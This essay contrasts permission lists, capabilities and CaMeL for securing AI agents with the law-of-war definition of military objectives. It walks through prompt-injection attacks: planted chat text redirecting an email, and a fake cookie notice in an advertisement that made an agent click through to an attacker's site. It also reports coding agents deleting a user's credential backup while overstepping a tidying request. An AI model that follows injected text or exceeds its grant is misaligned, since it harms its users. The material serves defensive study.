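Writing rules in plain language instead of patterns does not necessarily help either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) tested reusable plain-language rules about consequences, written by people without professional software backgrounds. In the study, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. User-written rules stopped less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model.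 In most cases of overreach, though, a person had explicitly approved the action when it came up, so the rules were not the only weak point.

Poor upkeep therefore explains part of the problem, especially where a team has allowed a whole program but needs only two or three of its commands. For interpreters and rules about meaning, the problem is with lists themselves. Anthropic's auto mode similarly keeps narrow allow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, but sets aside rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, so the reviewing model checks the commands those rules would have allowed.

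### The case for lists

Lists are faster than a judge and can be cheaper. A computer can compare a command with a few dozen patterns in almost no time, whereas each check by Claude Code's reviewing model normally delays the command and also adds to the bill for some accounts.

These lists are also easy to inspect. A team can keep its rules in the same repository as its code, where colleagues can see who changed what. Codex has a command that shows which rules apply to a given command and what the decision would be, so a developer can check the rules before the agent runs anything. By contrast, Yan points out that a developer who writes "never" in a prose instruction file gets no sign of whether anything will enforce it.

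A list returns the same result for the same text every time, unless someone changes the rules or the software that applies them. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, twelve of which avoid relying on a model to decide whether an action complies with the policy. They consider this more predictable and robust than review by a model, but say it requires exact specifications, which take effort to write. None of the 21 systems fully combined enforcement without a model, little work for the user, and a formally grounded policy.

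Finally, arguments can't change what a list allows, whereas a plea of urgency was enough to sway the purchasing assistants. In auto mode, if a user tells Claude Code not to push, the reviewing model treats this as a reason to block pushes. But the model has to find the instruction in the conversation each time, and the instruction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for "a hard guarantee".

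That guarantee covers only commands that match the rule. Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a shell command is not a security boundary around the program. Docker gives a similar warning about its permissions, and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, describes its allowlist and model review as best-effort guardrails. A deny rule reliably stops an agent from running a command in its usual form by mistake, but it offers much less protection against someone deliberately trying to get around it.

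### Where lists work well

Lists work best when the text of a request largely determines its effect. This is often true of tools with a single function, so a rule can name the tool without having to cover different ways of writing a command. Docker's example is a read-only agent that may read files, list folders and search, but may not write, edit or use the shell. When a deny rule in Claude Code names an entire tool, Claude Code also removes that tool from the list given to the model. Reading can still be harmful because a file may contain passwords. This matters more if the agent can also send data elsewhere, which Docker's read-only agent can't do through the shell.

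Lists of allowed commands also suit narrow jobs that hardly change. An agent that runs the same tests every night and writes a summary might need about four commands, so its team can list those and refuse everything else. If they forget one, the first run fails and they add it, and the list then needs little attention until the job changes. Claude Code's dontAsk mode and Docker's restricted mode serve unattended work like this. Cursor's *Run Modes* likewise suggests its allowlist mode for "a small set of trusted repeat actions", though it recommends a combination of allowlist, sandbox and reviewing model for most people. A short allowlist works poorly for an agent that has to find and fix an unfamiliar bug, because neither the user nor the agent knows at the start which commands the work will require.

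## Capabilities, which grant one object instead of a kind

Lists handle interpreters badly because a single entry has to cover every script the agent might write. Another approach is to limit which objects the running program can use, regardless of the command's text. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names one object and carries the right to use it in stated ways, such as reading a file but not changing it. In a system built this way, a program can use only the objects for which it holds a capability. A Python script without a capability for the password file cannot open it, whatever the script contains.

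In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), Dennis and Van Horn introduced the word "capability" in a design for a hypothetical operating system that would run several programs at once. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, they wanted one mechanism for several problems, including sharing objects, naming them and protecting running programs. *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) describes their capability as a pair consisting of an object's name and a set of access rights. In most capability systems, the operating system stores capabilities separately from ordinary data, so a program cannot forge one by writing the right characters.

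### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the accident, which involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run.

1. A customer who ran the compiler could type the name of a file to receive debugging output.
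2. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file called STAT, in a directory called SYSX. To make this possible, the staff gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory.
3. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.
4. A customer learned this name and typed it as the destination for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system found the compiler's licence and allowed the request, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

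Every check worked as designed. The licence was a category permission for all files in one directory, so the customer, who had no right to change BILL, could use the compiler's right by typing the file's name. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted on authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and could not specify which to use for each file.

The obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler could refuse any file in SYSX, but some customers might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse BILL by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. Tymshare's general rules for opening files had already grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new clause that allowed a category of cases made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke a legitimate program. Tymshare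 then let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability for STAT and uses it to write statistics. The customer passes the compiler a capability for the debugging output file instead of typing the file's name. A customer without a capability for BILL cannot pass one, so the attack cannot start. The compiler also doesn't need a licence for the whole directory, and nobody has to list the sensitive files.

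AI agents are in much the same position as the compiler, since they act with their users' authority while reading text that strangers wrote. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an agent reads, to make the agent follow the attacker instead of its user. *AgentCap* (2026) points out that the attack need not bypass any authorisation check, because the agent already has the authority the attacker wants. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) traces confused-deputy failures to common software for building agents, which by default treats giving an agent a tool as authorising its use.

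### Ambient authority

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. On a Unix computer, a program asks to open a file by name without presenting a credential for that file, and the request succeeds or fails depending on whose account the program runs under. Shell commands work this way too, so a script that an agent launches can usually open anything its user can.

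Unix stores with each object a record of who may use it. Computer scientists often picture permissions as a table with a row for each program or user and a column for each object. An access control list is one column of the table, and a list of one program's or user's capabilities is one row. Miller and colleagues argue that although the two seem to hold the same information, the table leaves out how permissions change over time and how a program refers to an object. A capability carries both an object's name and the right to use it, while under access control lists these come from different places. In Hardy's story, the customer supplied the name and the licence supplied the right. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

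Removing ambient authority does not prevent every confused deputy. Miller and colleagues compare a careless program to someone who tries every key on the ring until a door opens. A safe program has to keep track of what each right is for, which is hard for a language model because it processes its user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text.

### Passing on rights and taking them back

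The holder of a capability can pass on a weaker version of it, which is called attenuation. An agent that may read and change a report could give a second agent a capability that only allows reading it. The second agent can't get the right to change the report by asking the operating system, because none of the capabilities it holds includes that right.

Revocation, or withdrawing access, takes more work because nobody can remove a capability from the program that holds it. The usual solution is a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the real object. Suppose a user wants an agent to have access to her calendar until Friday. She gives the agent a capability for the forwarder and keeps the ability to switch the forwarder off. When she switches it off on Friday, the agent's capability stops working, as do any copies the agent gave to other agents. The agent can still keep whatever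 it has already read.

In a mailing-list post named after the earlier paper *Capability Myths Demolished*, Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. Miller and colleagues trace forwarders, which might look like such an extension, to D. D. Redell's 1974 thesis, so forwarders were not added later to answer objections.

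### Judging once, at the grant

A capability grants access to one object chosen in advance, which distinguishes it from both a category permission and a judgment made at the moment of action. Suppose a user asks an agent to correct the spelling in one report and gives it a capability to read and change that file. She makes the judgment when she chooses the file. The system then enforces her choice mechanically, and the agent can make 200 edits without anyone deciding again whether to allow them. A rule that opened the whole folder would also cover a contract that a colleague saves there tomorrow, which she never considered.

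The user knows her purpose when she makes the grant, but the software does not check each later edit against it. A capability also gives little protection if its one object is large. A capability for an entire folder or database covers whatever people add later, so in practice it works like a category permission. Some permissions called capabilities are not limited to one object. Miller and colleagues note that one of the "POSIX capabilities", a set of privileges for Unix-like systems, lets a program change the owner of any file on the machine.

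### Working out who could gain access

Because holders can pass rights on, anyone granting a right needs to know where it might end up. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this question with the table described above. In their model, *S* is the set of subjects, such as running programs, *O* is the set of objects, and

*P*[*s*, *o*] ⊆ *R*

is the set of rights that subject *s* has over object *o*, chosen from a fixed set *R*. A system has a fixed list of commands, each of which checks for certain rights and then changes the table. For example, the owner of a file can give someone else the right to read it. A starting table is safe for a right *r* if no sequence of commands can ever enter *r* in a cell that did not already contain it. Since some sharing is harmless, a user would first remove the people she trusts from the table and then ask whether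 the right could still spread.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system and every starting table. Their proof builds a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of permissions. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject that owns the subject for the next cell. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's current state. Commands change these rights as the machine would change its tape, and create a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. A particular right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always decide whether that right will appear could also decide whether any Turing machine will finish, which is known to be impossible.

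The theorem rules out a single method that works for all systems, but many actual systems can still be checked. Harrison and colleagues wrote that the result should not discourage people who verify operating systems. They showed that the question is decidable when each command makes only one change, although they considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof about how much computation that case needs. The question is also decidable if no command can create anything new, but deciding it can take an impractical amount of computation.

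The take-grant model fixes the rules in advance, which makes it easy to determine whether a program can obtain a right. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) gives four rules. A program with a "take" right over another can copy that program's rights, and a program with a "grant" right over another can give that program any right it holds itself. A program can also create something new and receive rights over it, or give up rights it holds. When only active programs are involved, *p* can obtain a right to *q* exactly when some program already has that right and is connected to *p* by a chain of take or grant links, which can point in either direction. Passive objects such as folders make the condition longer, but an algorithm can still check it in time proportional to the size of the network.

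For example, suppose an agent can read a payroll file and grant rights to a helper, and a reporting tool can take rights from the helper. The tool can gain access to the file because the agent can grant the read right to the helper, and the tool can then take it. If someone removes the only link between the agent and the helper, no sequence of steps will get the right to the tool. The test gives the worst case because it assumes that everyone cooperates in spreading the right.

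*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) finds undecidability in AI agents too, proving that no checker can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate a fixed set of permissions. The proof uses an agent that simulates an arbitrary computation and deletes the system's root folder only if the computation finishes. The paper concludes that fixed permissions cannot govern agents. That conclusion is too strong, because a gate can block an action without predicting whether the agent will attempt it. If the agent has no capability for the root folder, it cannot delete the folder, whether or not the computation finishes. The paper's argument is stronger for actions that the permissions allow. An agent with permission to read email can summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links, and analysing who holds which rights cannot distinguish between these uses.

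### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies some of these ideas to prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models, an arrangement that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees emails, web pages or other untrusted material. A quarantined model extracts information from that material but cannot use tools. An ordinary program called the interpreter carries out the plan and makes the tool calls.

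The interpreter also tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before a tool call runs, a policy written in Python checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a group chat and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm. The privileged model writes a three-step plan: fetch the chat messages, have the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and email the meeting time to that address. A stranger who can post in the chat could attack the plan in two ways.

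- The stranger writes that the assistant should send the customer list to an outside address. Only the quarantined model reads this, and it has no tools. The plan contains no step that fetches or sends a customer list, so nothing happens.
- The stranger writes that Bob has a new address, which is really the stranger's own. The quarantined model may believe this and return the false address. The plan is unchanged, but the message would now go to the wrong person. The address has a tag showing that it came from the chat, so a policy that requires a trusted source for recipients blocks the message.

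The same policy blocks the message even when the address is genuine, because that address also came from the chat. The agent could finish the task if it took the address from the user's contacts and the policy counted those as trusted. A policy could also use the tags that limit readers. If the message quoted a private document, the policy could stop it from going to anyone not permitted to read that document.

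Hardy's capabilities give a program the right to use an object, while CaMeL's tags record facts about a piece of data, which policies use to restrict where the data may go. In both cases, the protection does not depend on a model recognising an attack. CaMeL still relies on categories. "Recipients must come from a trusted source" is a fixed rule, although it depends on a value's history, which a rule that matches only the text of a command cannot take into account.

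### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of agent tasks in four simulated settings (banking, office work, the messaging service Slack and travel), with prompt injections planted in the material the agent reads. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces earlier AgentDojo results for CaMeL, in which security hardly depended on which model wrote the plans. One of 963 attacks succeeded with OpenAI's o4-mini-high, and none did with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice of model had a much larger effect on the share of tasks completed. With o4-mini-high, CaMeL's completion rate ranged from 62.5% in banking to 81.4% in office work. With Gemini, it was around half in three of the settings and 1.4% in travel.

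A later rerun was less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL's released code and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system, which lets the agent see results and then choose its next step, completed 59. Missing documentation may explain some of the difference between the two sets of CaMeL results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, found that the privileged model needs a description of each tool's output format in advance, because it writes code to handle results it will never see. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include the output format.

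*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) ran CaMeL on the 21 Slack tasks with no attack under way, both with and without its policies. Even without policies, the two models remain separate, so injected text cannot add steps to the plan.

| Model | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 |

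CaMeL's policies stopped about two thirds of the tasks that the agent could otherwise complete. There was no attacker, so all of the blocked tasks were legitimate, as when the policy blocks a message to Bob's real address. The competing system in the same study also completed fewer tasks with its policies on, falling from between 14 and 18 to between 8 and 10. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) similarly reports that turning on the policies halves CaMeL's success on the banking tasks.

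A team could reasonably separate the two models for most work and keep strict policies for actions such as payments, where a misdirected call is costly. But without policies, the second attack on Bob's message would succeed.

### Successors and computer use

Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's tracking can leak secrets. In their example, a program sets the variable "rich" to true, changes it to false if the bank balance is low, and sends an email only if "rich" is still true. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it. If the balance is high, that step never runs, so "rich" stays public and the program sends the email, which reveals that the balance is high. To replace CaMeL, they built a small programming language with a computer-checked proof that its tracking prevents such leaks. An agent written in this language resisted the attacks in all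 but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL running without policies.

Another weakness is that CaMeL examines calls one at a time as the plan runs. *CaMeLoT*, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before it starts. If a rule forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval, *CaMeLoT* rejects a plan that would do so and returns it to the privileged model for repair.

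Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way because they normally look at the screen before every action, which exposes the planner to anything an attacker can display. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the privileged model write a plan with branches for situations it might encounter, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A separate model looks at the screen and reports which situation applies. The average plan had 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with about 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo, and roughly half of it was branches that never run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models reach without the restriction.

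An attacker still cannot add a step to the plan, but can influence which branch the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent, following its plan for closing cookie notices, clicked through to the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies would be hard to use here. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click is only a pair of coordinates. The same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious page, so permission to click is close to permission to do anything the screen allows.

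### Choosing the grant

A capability is only as narrow as the person or program granting it makes it, and models do not yet reliably choose the right scope. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduces AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic terminal tasks in which a model must decide, before starting, which files the agent may read, write or execute. According to the summary in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), leading models withheld access that a task needed and also granted access that it did not need. A looser setting could correct a model that is only too cautious, but it would not fix one that makes both mistakes in the same grant.

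Even a perfect chooser may not find a single right answer, because some tasks have more than one smallest sufficient set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services and found this in 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks using Microsoft's interface and 3.2% of those using Google's. The alternative sets always allow different operations. This also complicates the test in *Aletheia*, which checks permissions one at a time. If either of two permissions would be enough, each looks unnecessary while the other is present, but removing both makes the task fail. *Incomparable Minima* recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant, who then chooses between them.

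A capability for one message offers little protection if the tool behind it holds a password for the whole mailbox and the agent can call that tool directly. *AgentCap* puts a separate gateway in front of the tools and issues short-lived, signed capabilities, each limited to an action, a resource, a session and a number of uses. This helps only if every call goes through the gateway. Many coding agents still run with their user's full access to files, which can cause harm even without an attacker. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four agents received a casual request to tidy a folder of five files, two of which were rubbish, and three deleted a backup of the user's credentials. Capabilities limited to the two rubbish files would have prevented this, but someone would first have had to identify those files, which was most of the task.

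Open-ended work makes choosing in advance harder still. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of debugging, where nobody knows at the start which files or logs the agent will need. A fixed plan can also fail for harmless reasons, such as missing software. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or permissions, so the benchmark probably understates this problem. Xiang and colleagues would let the agent request changes as it works, and a model would judge each request from a short structured summary instead of raw web pages or emails. The agent could then receive a capability for a log file when it finds that it needs the file. But untrusted material may have prompted the request, so this design still relies on case-by-case judgment, though the model has fewer decisions to make and reads less text that could mislead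 it.

An agent can also misuse a capability it properly holds. *AgentCap* notes that limiting a capability's scope is not enough when an attacker can change the details of an otherwise legitimate operation, such as the recipient of a payment. The agent correcting a report could delete half the report's paragraphs, because the right to change the file covers both actions. It could not change any other file, though, and restoring a saved copy of the report would undo the damage.

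## How the law of war defines a lawful target

For much of the twentieth century, lawyers tried to list what bombers could lawfully attack, much as programmers now list what agents may act on. Two drafts with such lists, from 1923 and 1956, never became treaties. In 1977, states adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which instead contains a definition that attackers must apply to each object at the time of the attack.

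The definition serves the principle of distinction, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Yoram Dinstein (2002) points out in *Legitimate Military Objectives Under The Current Jus In Bello* that the Protocol's concept of an attack covers a sniper's single bullet as well as an air raid.

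The Protocol defines civilian objects only as all objects that are not military objectives. Sassòli and Cameron (2006), in *The Protection of Civilian Objects*, call it unusual for this body of law to define what is permitted, but they consider it unavoidable because almost any object can become military through the way an army uses it. The result resembles a fail-safe default, since an object that does not meet the definition of a military objective stays protected.

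### The two-part test

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It contributes effectively to military action because of its nature, location, purpose or use.
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it, wholly or partly, offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

Neutralising an object means denying the enemy its use without destroying it. The first condition gives four grounds on which an object can contribute:

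- **Nature** is the object's built-in character. A warship contributes to military action because of what it is.
- **Location** covers places that matter whatever stands on them, such as a hill that overlooks the only road through a valley.
- **Purpose** means intended future use. A bridge qualifies if an enemy column is about to cross it.
- **Use** means present function. A hotel qualifies while it houses troops.

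Purpose is the easiest ground to abuse, because the attacker has to judge what the enemy intends. Dinstein would require the attacker to know the enemy's intention rather than assume the worst. In 1944 the Allies bombed the abbey of Monte Cassino in Italy, partly because they assumed that no army could resist using such a good observation point, but the Germans had not used it. Dinstein also holds that if intelligence shows the enemy plans to store munitions in a school, nobody may attack the school until the munitions have arrived.

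The second condition excludes speculative and non-military advantages. Dinstein gives the example of bombing to change the enemy's negotiating position, which would be a political gain. Sassòli and Cameron similarly argue that public morale cannot be a target, since only tangible things can be. However, several states declared that they would assess the advantage from an attack as a whole, not from each part. A raid that achieves little by itself might then be justified because it distracts the enemy from the real assault.

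Suppose a road bridge stands well behind the front. On Monday only farm traffic crosses it. On Wednesday the attacker learns that an armoured column will cross that night, so the bridge contributes to military action through its purpose, and destroying it would delay the column. By Friday the column has moved to another sector and no other enemy force is near. Although the bridge itself has not changed, on this reading attacking it would be lawful only on Wednesday.

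Dinstein might well allow all three attacks. He thinks a bridge is normally a lawful target, unless it has no actual or potential military use to the enemy. He is arguing against Frits Kalshoven, who compared bridges to schools and thought the status of each depends entirely on the situation. Although the treaty contains a definition and no list, the two disagree about whether a category can decide most cases in advance.

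The same question arises for objects that are military by nature. Dinstein writes that these objects, including deserted barracks, are automatically legitimate targets in wartime. Sassòli and Cameron insist that both conditions apply to every object, so an attacker may not destroy even a tank if doing so would bring no military advantage. The wording of Article 52(2) supports their view. The disagreement probably matters little for a warship, since sinking one nearly always brings some advantage, but more for an empty barracks far from the fighting.

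An attack on a target that meets the test can still be unlawful. According to the ICRC, the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the attacker must take all feasible precautions. Sassòli and Cameron observe that violations of these two rules often cause more civilian damage than a broad definition of military objectives does.

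### From lists to a definition

States had already tried listing the targets that ships could bombard. A 1907 Hague convention included military works, arms depots, workshops that could serve the enemy's forces, and warships in harbour. In 1922 and 1923 a commission of jurists from six countries met at The Hague to draft rules for aircraft. The American draft specified which objects aircraft could bomb, while the British proposed the general term "military objective". The Americans complained that relying on this term alone left too much to the individual commander.

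The final text of the Hague Rules of Air Warfare used both a case-by-case test and a fixed list. Article 24 first required that destroying the objective give the attacker an obvious military advantage. It then limited bombing to military forces, military works, military establishments or depots, important and well-known centres of arms production, and lines of communication or transport used for military purposes. The list was closed, so an object not on it could not be bombed, however useful its destruction would be. For example, a strategically important hill with nobody on it does not appear to fit any entry.

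The Red Cross tried again after the Second World War with its *Draft Rules for the Limitation of the Dangers* (1957), which were completed in 1956 and discussed at a conference in New Delhi the following year. These rules also required two checks. An object had to belong to a category, listed in an annex, that was generally acknowledged to be of military importance. Even then, the rules prohibited attacking it if this offered no military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", a phrase that reappears in the 1977 treaty. The annex listed armed forces, barracks, fortifications and ministries. It also listed railways, roads, bridges, broadcasting stations and industries, provided they were of fundamental importance to the war or the military.

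Because the listed categories would go out of date, the Red Cross proposed that a group of experts review them at least every ten years (Benvenisti, 2022, *The Birth and Life of the Definition of Military Objectives*). The experts would have included people who understood military strategy and others concerned with protecting civilians.

The definition that replaced the lists came from the Institut de Droit International, a private body of elected international lawyers. Its author was Friedrich August von der Heydte, a West German law professor who had joined the Nazi party in 1933 and commanded paratroopers in the Second World War. In the 1960s he was preoccupied with guerrilla warfare, and Benvenisti argues that he wanted a rule that Western armies with accurate weapons could follow and guerrillas with crude ones could not. The Institut de Droit International (1969) adopted his text in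 Edinburgh by 60 votes to one, with two abstentions, and immediately passed it to the Red Cross.

| Text | Objects that can qualify | Advantage required | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Rules, 1923 | Those on a closed list | Obvious | Never became a treaty |
| Red Cross Draft Rules, 1956 | Those in categories listed in an annex | Some, at the time of the attack | No major power supported it |
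| Edinburgh Resolution, 1969 | Any that contribute effectively by nature, purpose or use, or have generally recognised military significance | Substantial, specific and immediate | Became the model for the 1977 text |
| Additional Protocol I, 1977 | Any that contribute effectively by nature, location, purpose or use | Definite, at the time of the attack | In force |

Both drafts with lists therefore also included some contextual judgment. In software terms, each combined an allowlist with a second check on whatever the allowlist let through. The 1977 text kept the second check but applied it to any kind of object, instead of only those on a list.

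### Why the lists disappeared

Politics explains much of why both lists failed. According to Benvenisti, critics of the 1923 rules considered them impractical or read them as stricter than they were, and the governments that had convened the commission did not pursue them. The 1956 draft failed mainly because it prohibited weapons whose harmful effects, including radioactive ones, could spread beyond their users' control, and no nuclear power was willing to accept that. Neither list ever governed a war, so these failures do not show that a list of targets would have worked badly.

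Sassòli and Cameron give several reasons for preferring a definition to a list. A definition adapts the attacker's obligations to the situation, allows an attack only when the particular operation requires one, and can stay current as weapons and technology change. It also discourages commanders from assuming that some objects are always open to attack or that others never are. The last reason is the strongest. A truck may carry soldiers in the morning and refugees in the afternoon, and a list reviewed every ten years could not track that change, though it might keep up with technology.

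The lists also required more judgment than they appear to. To apply the 1923 list, someone had to decide which arms factories were "important and well-known", and the 1956 annex repeatedly used the phrase "of fundamental military importance". An officer would still have had to assess how important a particular railway was, so such entries limit the possible targets but are standards as much as rules.

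### What the definition lost

Dinstein mainly objects that Article 52(2) gives people no workable way to check a target. The Protocol requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, but the definition is so abstract that two honest officers could reach different answers. Battlefield decisions also have to be quick. He would keep the definition and add a non-exhaustive list of examples. His own list has sixteen entries, including warships, military airfields, munitions factories and major railways.

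His proposal differs from the earlier drafts because an object missing from his list could still qualify under the definition. A list of examples would help an officer recognise clear cases, but it would not restrain one who wanted to attack something unusual. Only a closed list would do that, but it would also protect some objects that were helping the enemy fight.

Florentino Feliciano, a Filipino jurist who abstained in Edinburgh, warned that under von der Heydte's text a large enough military advantage could turn a non-military object into a military one. The 1977 text addresses this in part by requiring both an effective contribution and an advantage. But Dinstein quotes Sassòli and Bouvier's observation that in practice it is hard to imagine one without the other. If so, the second condition adds little protection, except when the timing changes, as it did for the bridge.

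Interpretations of the definition differ widely on whether it covers property that only helps to fund a war. The United States accepts most of the definition's wording as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty, but an American naval handbook replaces "military action" with the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". The handbook's example is the Union's destruction of raw cotton during the American Civil War, because cotton sales paid for most of the Confederacy's weapons. Dinstein considers the connection between cotton and military action too remote. If cotton qualifies because it earns money for the war, then so might coffee or bananas in a country that depends on exporting them, and eventually almost any civilian business. The 1923 list would have settled this case, since it had no entry for exports. The definition leaves the decision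 to whoever interprets "effective contribution". The same problem affects power grids and other objects that serve both civilians and armies.

### Categories that protect

States gave up on listing lawful targets but continued to list some objects that forces may not attack. Hospitals, cultural property, dams, dykes and nuclear power stations have special protection beyond what every civilian object receives. The ICRC (2017) traces the protection of medical units to the Geneva Convention of 1864. Some specially protected objects carry a distinctive emblem, according to Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Protected objects and property*. Forces can recognize a hospital from a distance by the red cross on its roof, but a test based on use provides no such visible sign.

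Sassòli and Cameron explain that an object can keep its special protection even after it becomes a military objective. Military use is enough to bring an ordinary school or hotel within Article 52(2). To attack a specially protected object, the attacker must meet further conditions, which differ by category.

| Category | When protection can end | Warning and authority |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and medical units | Someone uses them, outside their humanitarian duties, for acts harmful to the enemy | The attacker must give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the warning must go unheeded |
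| Cultural property, under the 1999 Second Protocol to the 1954 Hague Convention | Its function has made it a military objective, and no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage | Normally the commander of at least a battalion decides; effective advance warning if circumstances permit |
| Cultural property with "enhanced protection" under the same Protocol | Its use has made it a military objective, and an attack is the only feasible way to end that use | Except in immediate self-defence, the highest operational level of command gives the order, after a warning and reasonable time to comply |
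| Dams and dykes | They serve a function other than their normal one, in regular, significant and direct support of military operations, and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support | No separate procedure; the general duty to warn civilians applies unless circumstances do not permit |
| Nuclear power stations | They supply electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations, and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support | The same general duty |

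Placing a machine gun on a hospital's roof is an act harmful to the enemy, so the hospital can lose its protection, but the attacker must first warn those inside. If they remove the gun in time, the hospital stays protected. If they don't, the attacker must still consider whether the expected harm to patients would be excessive. Treating wounded soldiers does not count as a harmful act, and neither does storing small arms taken from patients and not yet handed over.

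The warning gives the people who control the hospital a chance to stop the misuse or show the attacker that it is mistaken. Claude Code's deny rules are flat prohibitions with no equivalent step. A flat prohibition would work badly for hospitals, because an army that knew the enemy could never fire back would have a strong reason to put guns there. Letting each commander decide freely would be worse, since a commander under pressure may see threats that don't exist. The procedure limits who may set aside a hospital's protected status, on what grounds, and how quickly.

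The procedures vary in strictness. A force under fire from a hospital may have no time to warn anyone, and the phrase "where appropriate" allows for this. The rules for dams and nuclear stations set demanding conditions but no fixed chain of approval. They apply only when an attack could release dangerous forces, such as floodwater or radiation, and cause severe civilian losses. Dinstein notes that these rules were new in 1977 and bind only states that have joined the Protocol. The 1999 rules on cultural property likewise bind only the states that accepted them.

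### When the attacker is unsure

A test that depends on use will often leave the attacker uncertain. Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt about whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. The article's examples are places of worship, houses and schools. Evidence can overturn the presumption, as when a sniper fires from a minaret. During the drafting, some states proposed an exception for objects in the zone where opposing forces were in contact, but it failed.

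The presumption relies on a category, because it covers only objects that are normally civilian. From the air, a passenger train may look the same as one carrying troops, and Dinstein considers an intercity train a lawful target if nothing reveals that its passengers are civilians. Someone who regards passenger trains as normally civilian would apply Article 52(3) and reach the opposite result. The treaty also does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption, and Dinstein calls this unclear.

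The United States signed but never ratified the Protocol, and long rejected this rule. In its 1992 report to Congress on the Gulf War, the Department of Defense objected that the presumption moved the burden of determining an object's use from the defender, who knows the facts, to the attacker, who often doesn't. The department also feared that defenders would have less reason to keep military equipment away from civilians. In its 2015 Law of War Manual, it denied that customary law contained any such presumption.

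In July 2023 the department revised the manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This brings the American position much closer to Article 52(3), and in one respect the presumption is broader, because it is not limited to objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes. However, an American commander may still act on information that points to a military objective even if some doubt remains, while under the Protocol it is still debatable whether the remaining doubt is enough to forbid the attack.

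### No-strike lists

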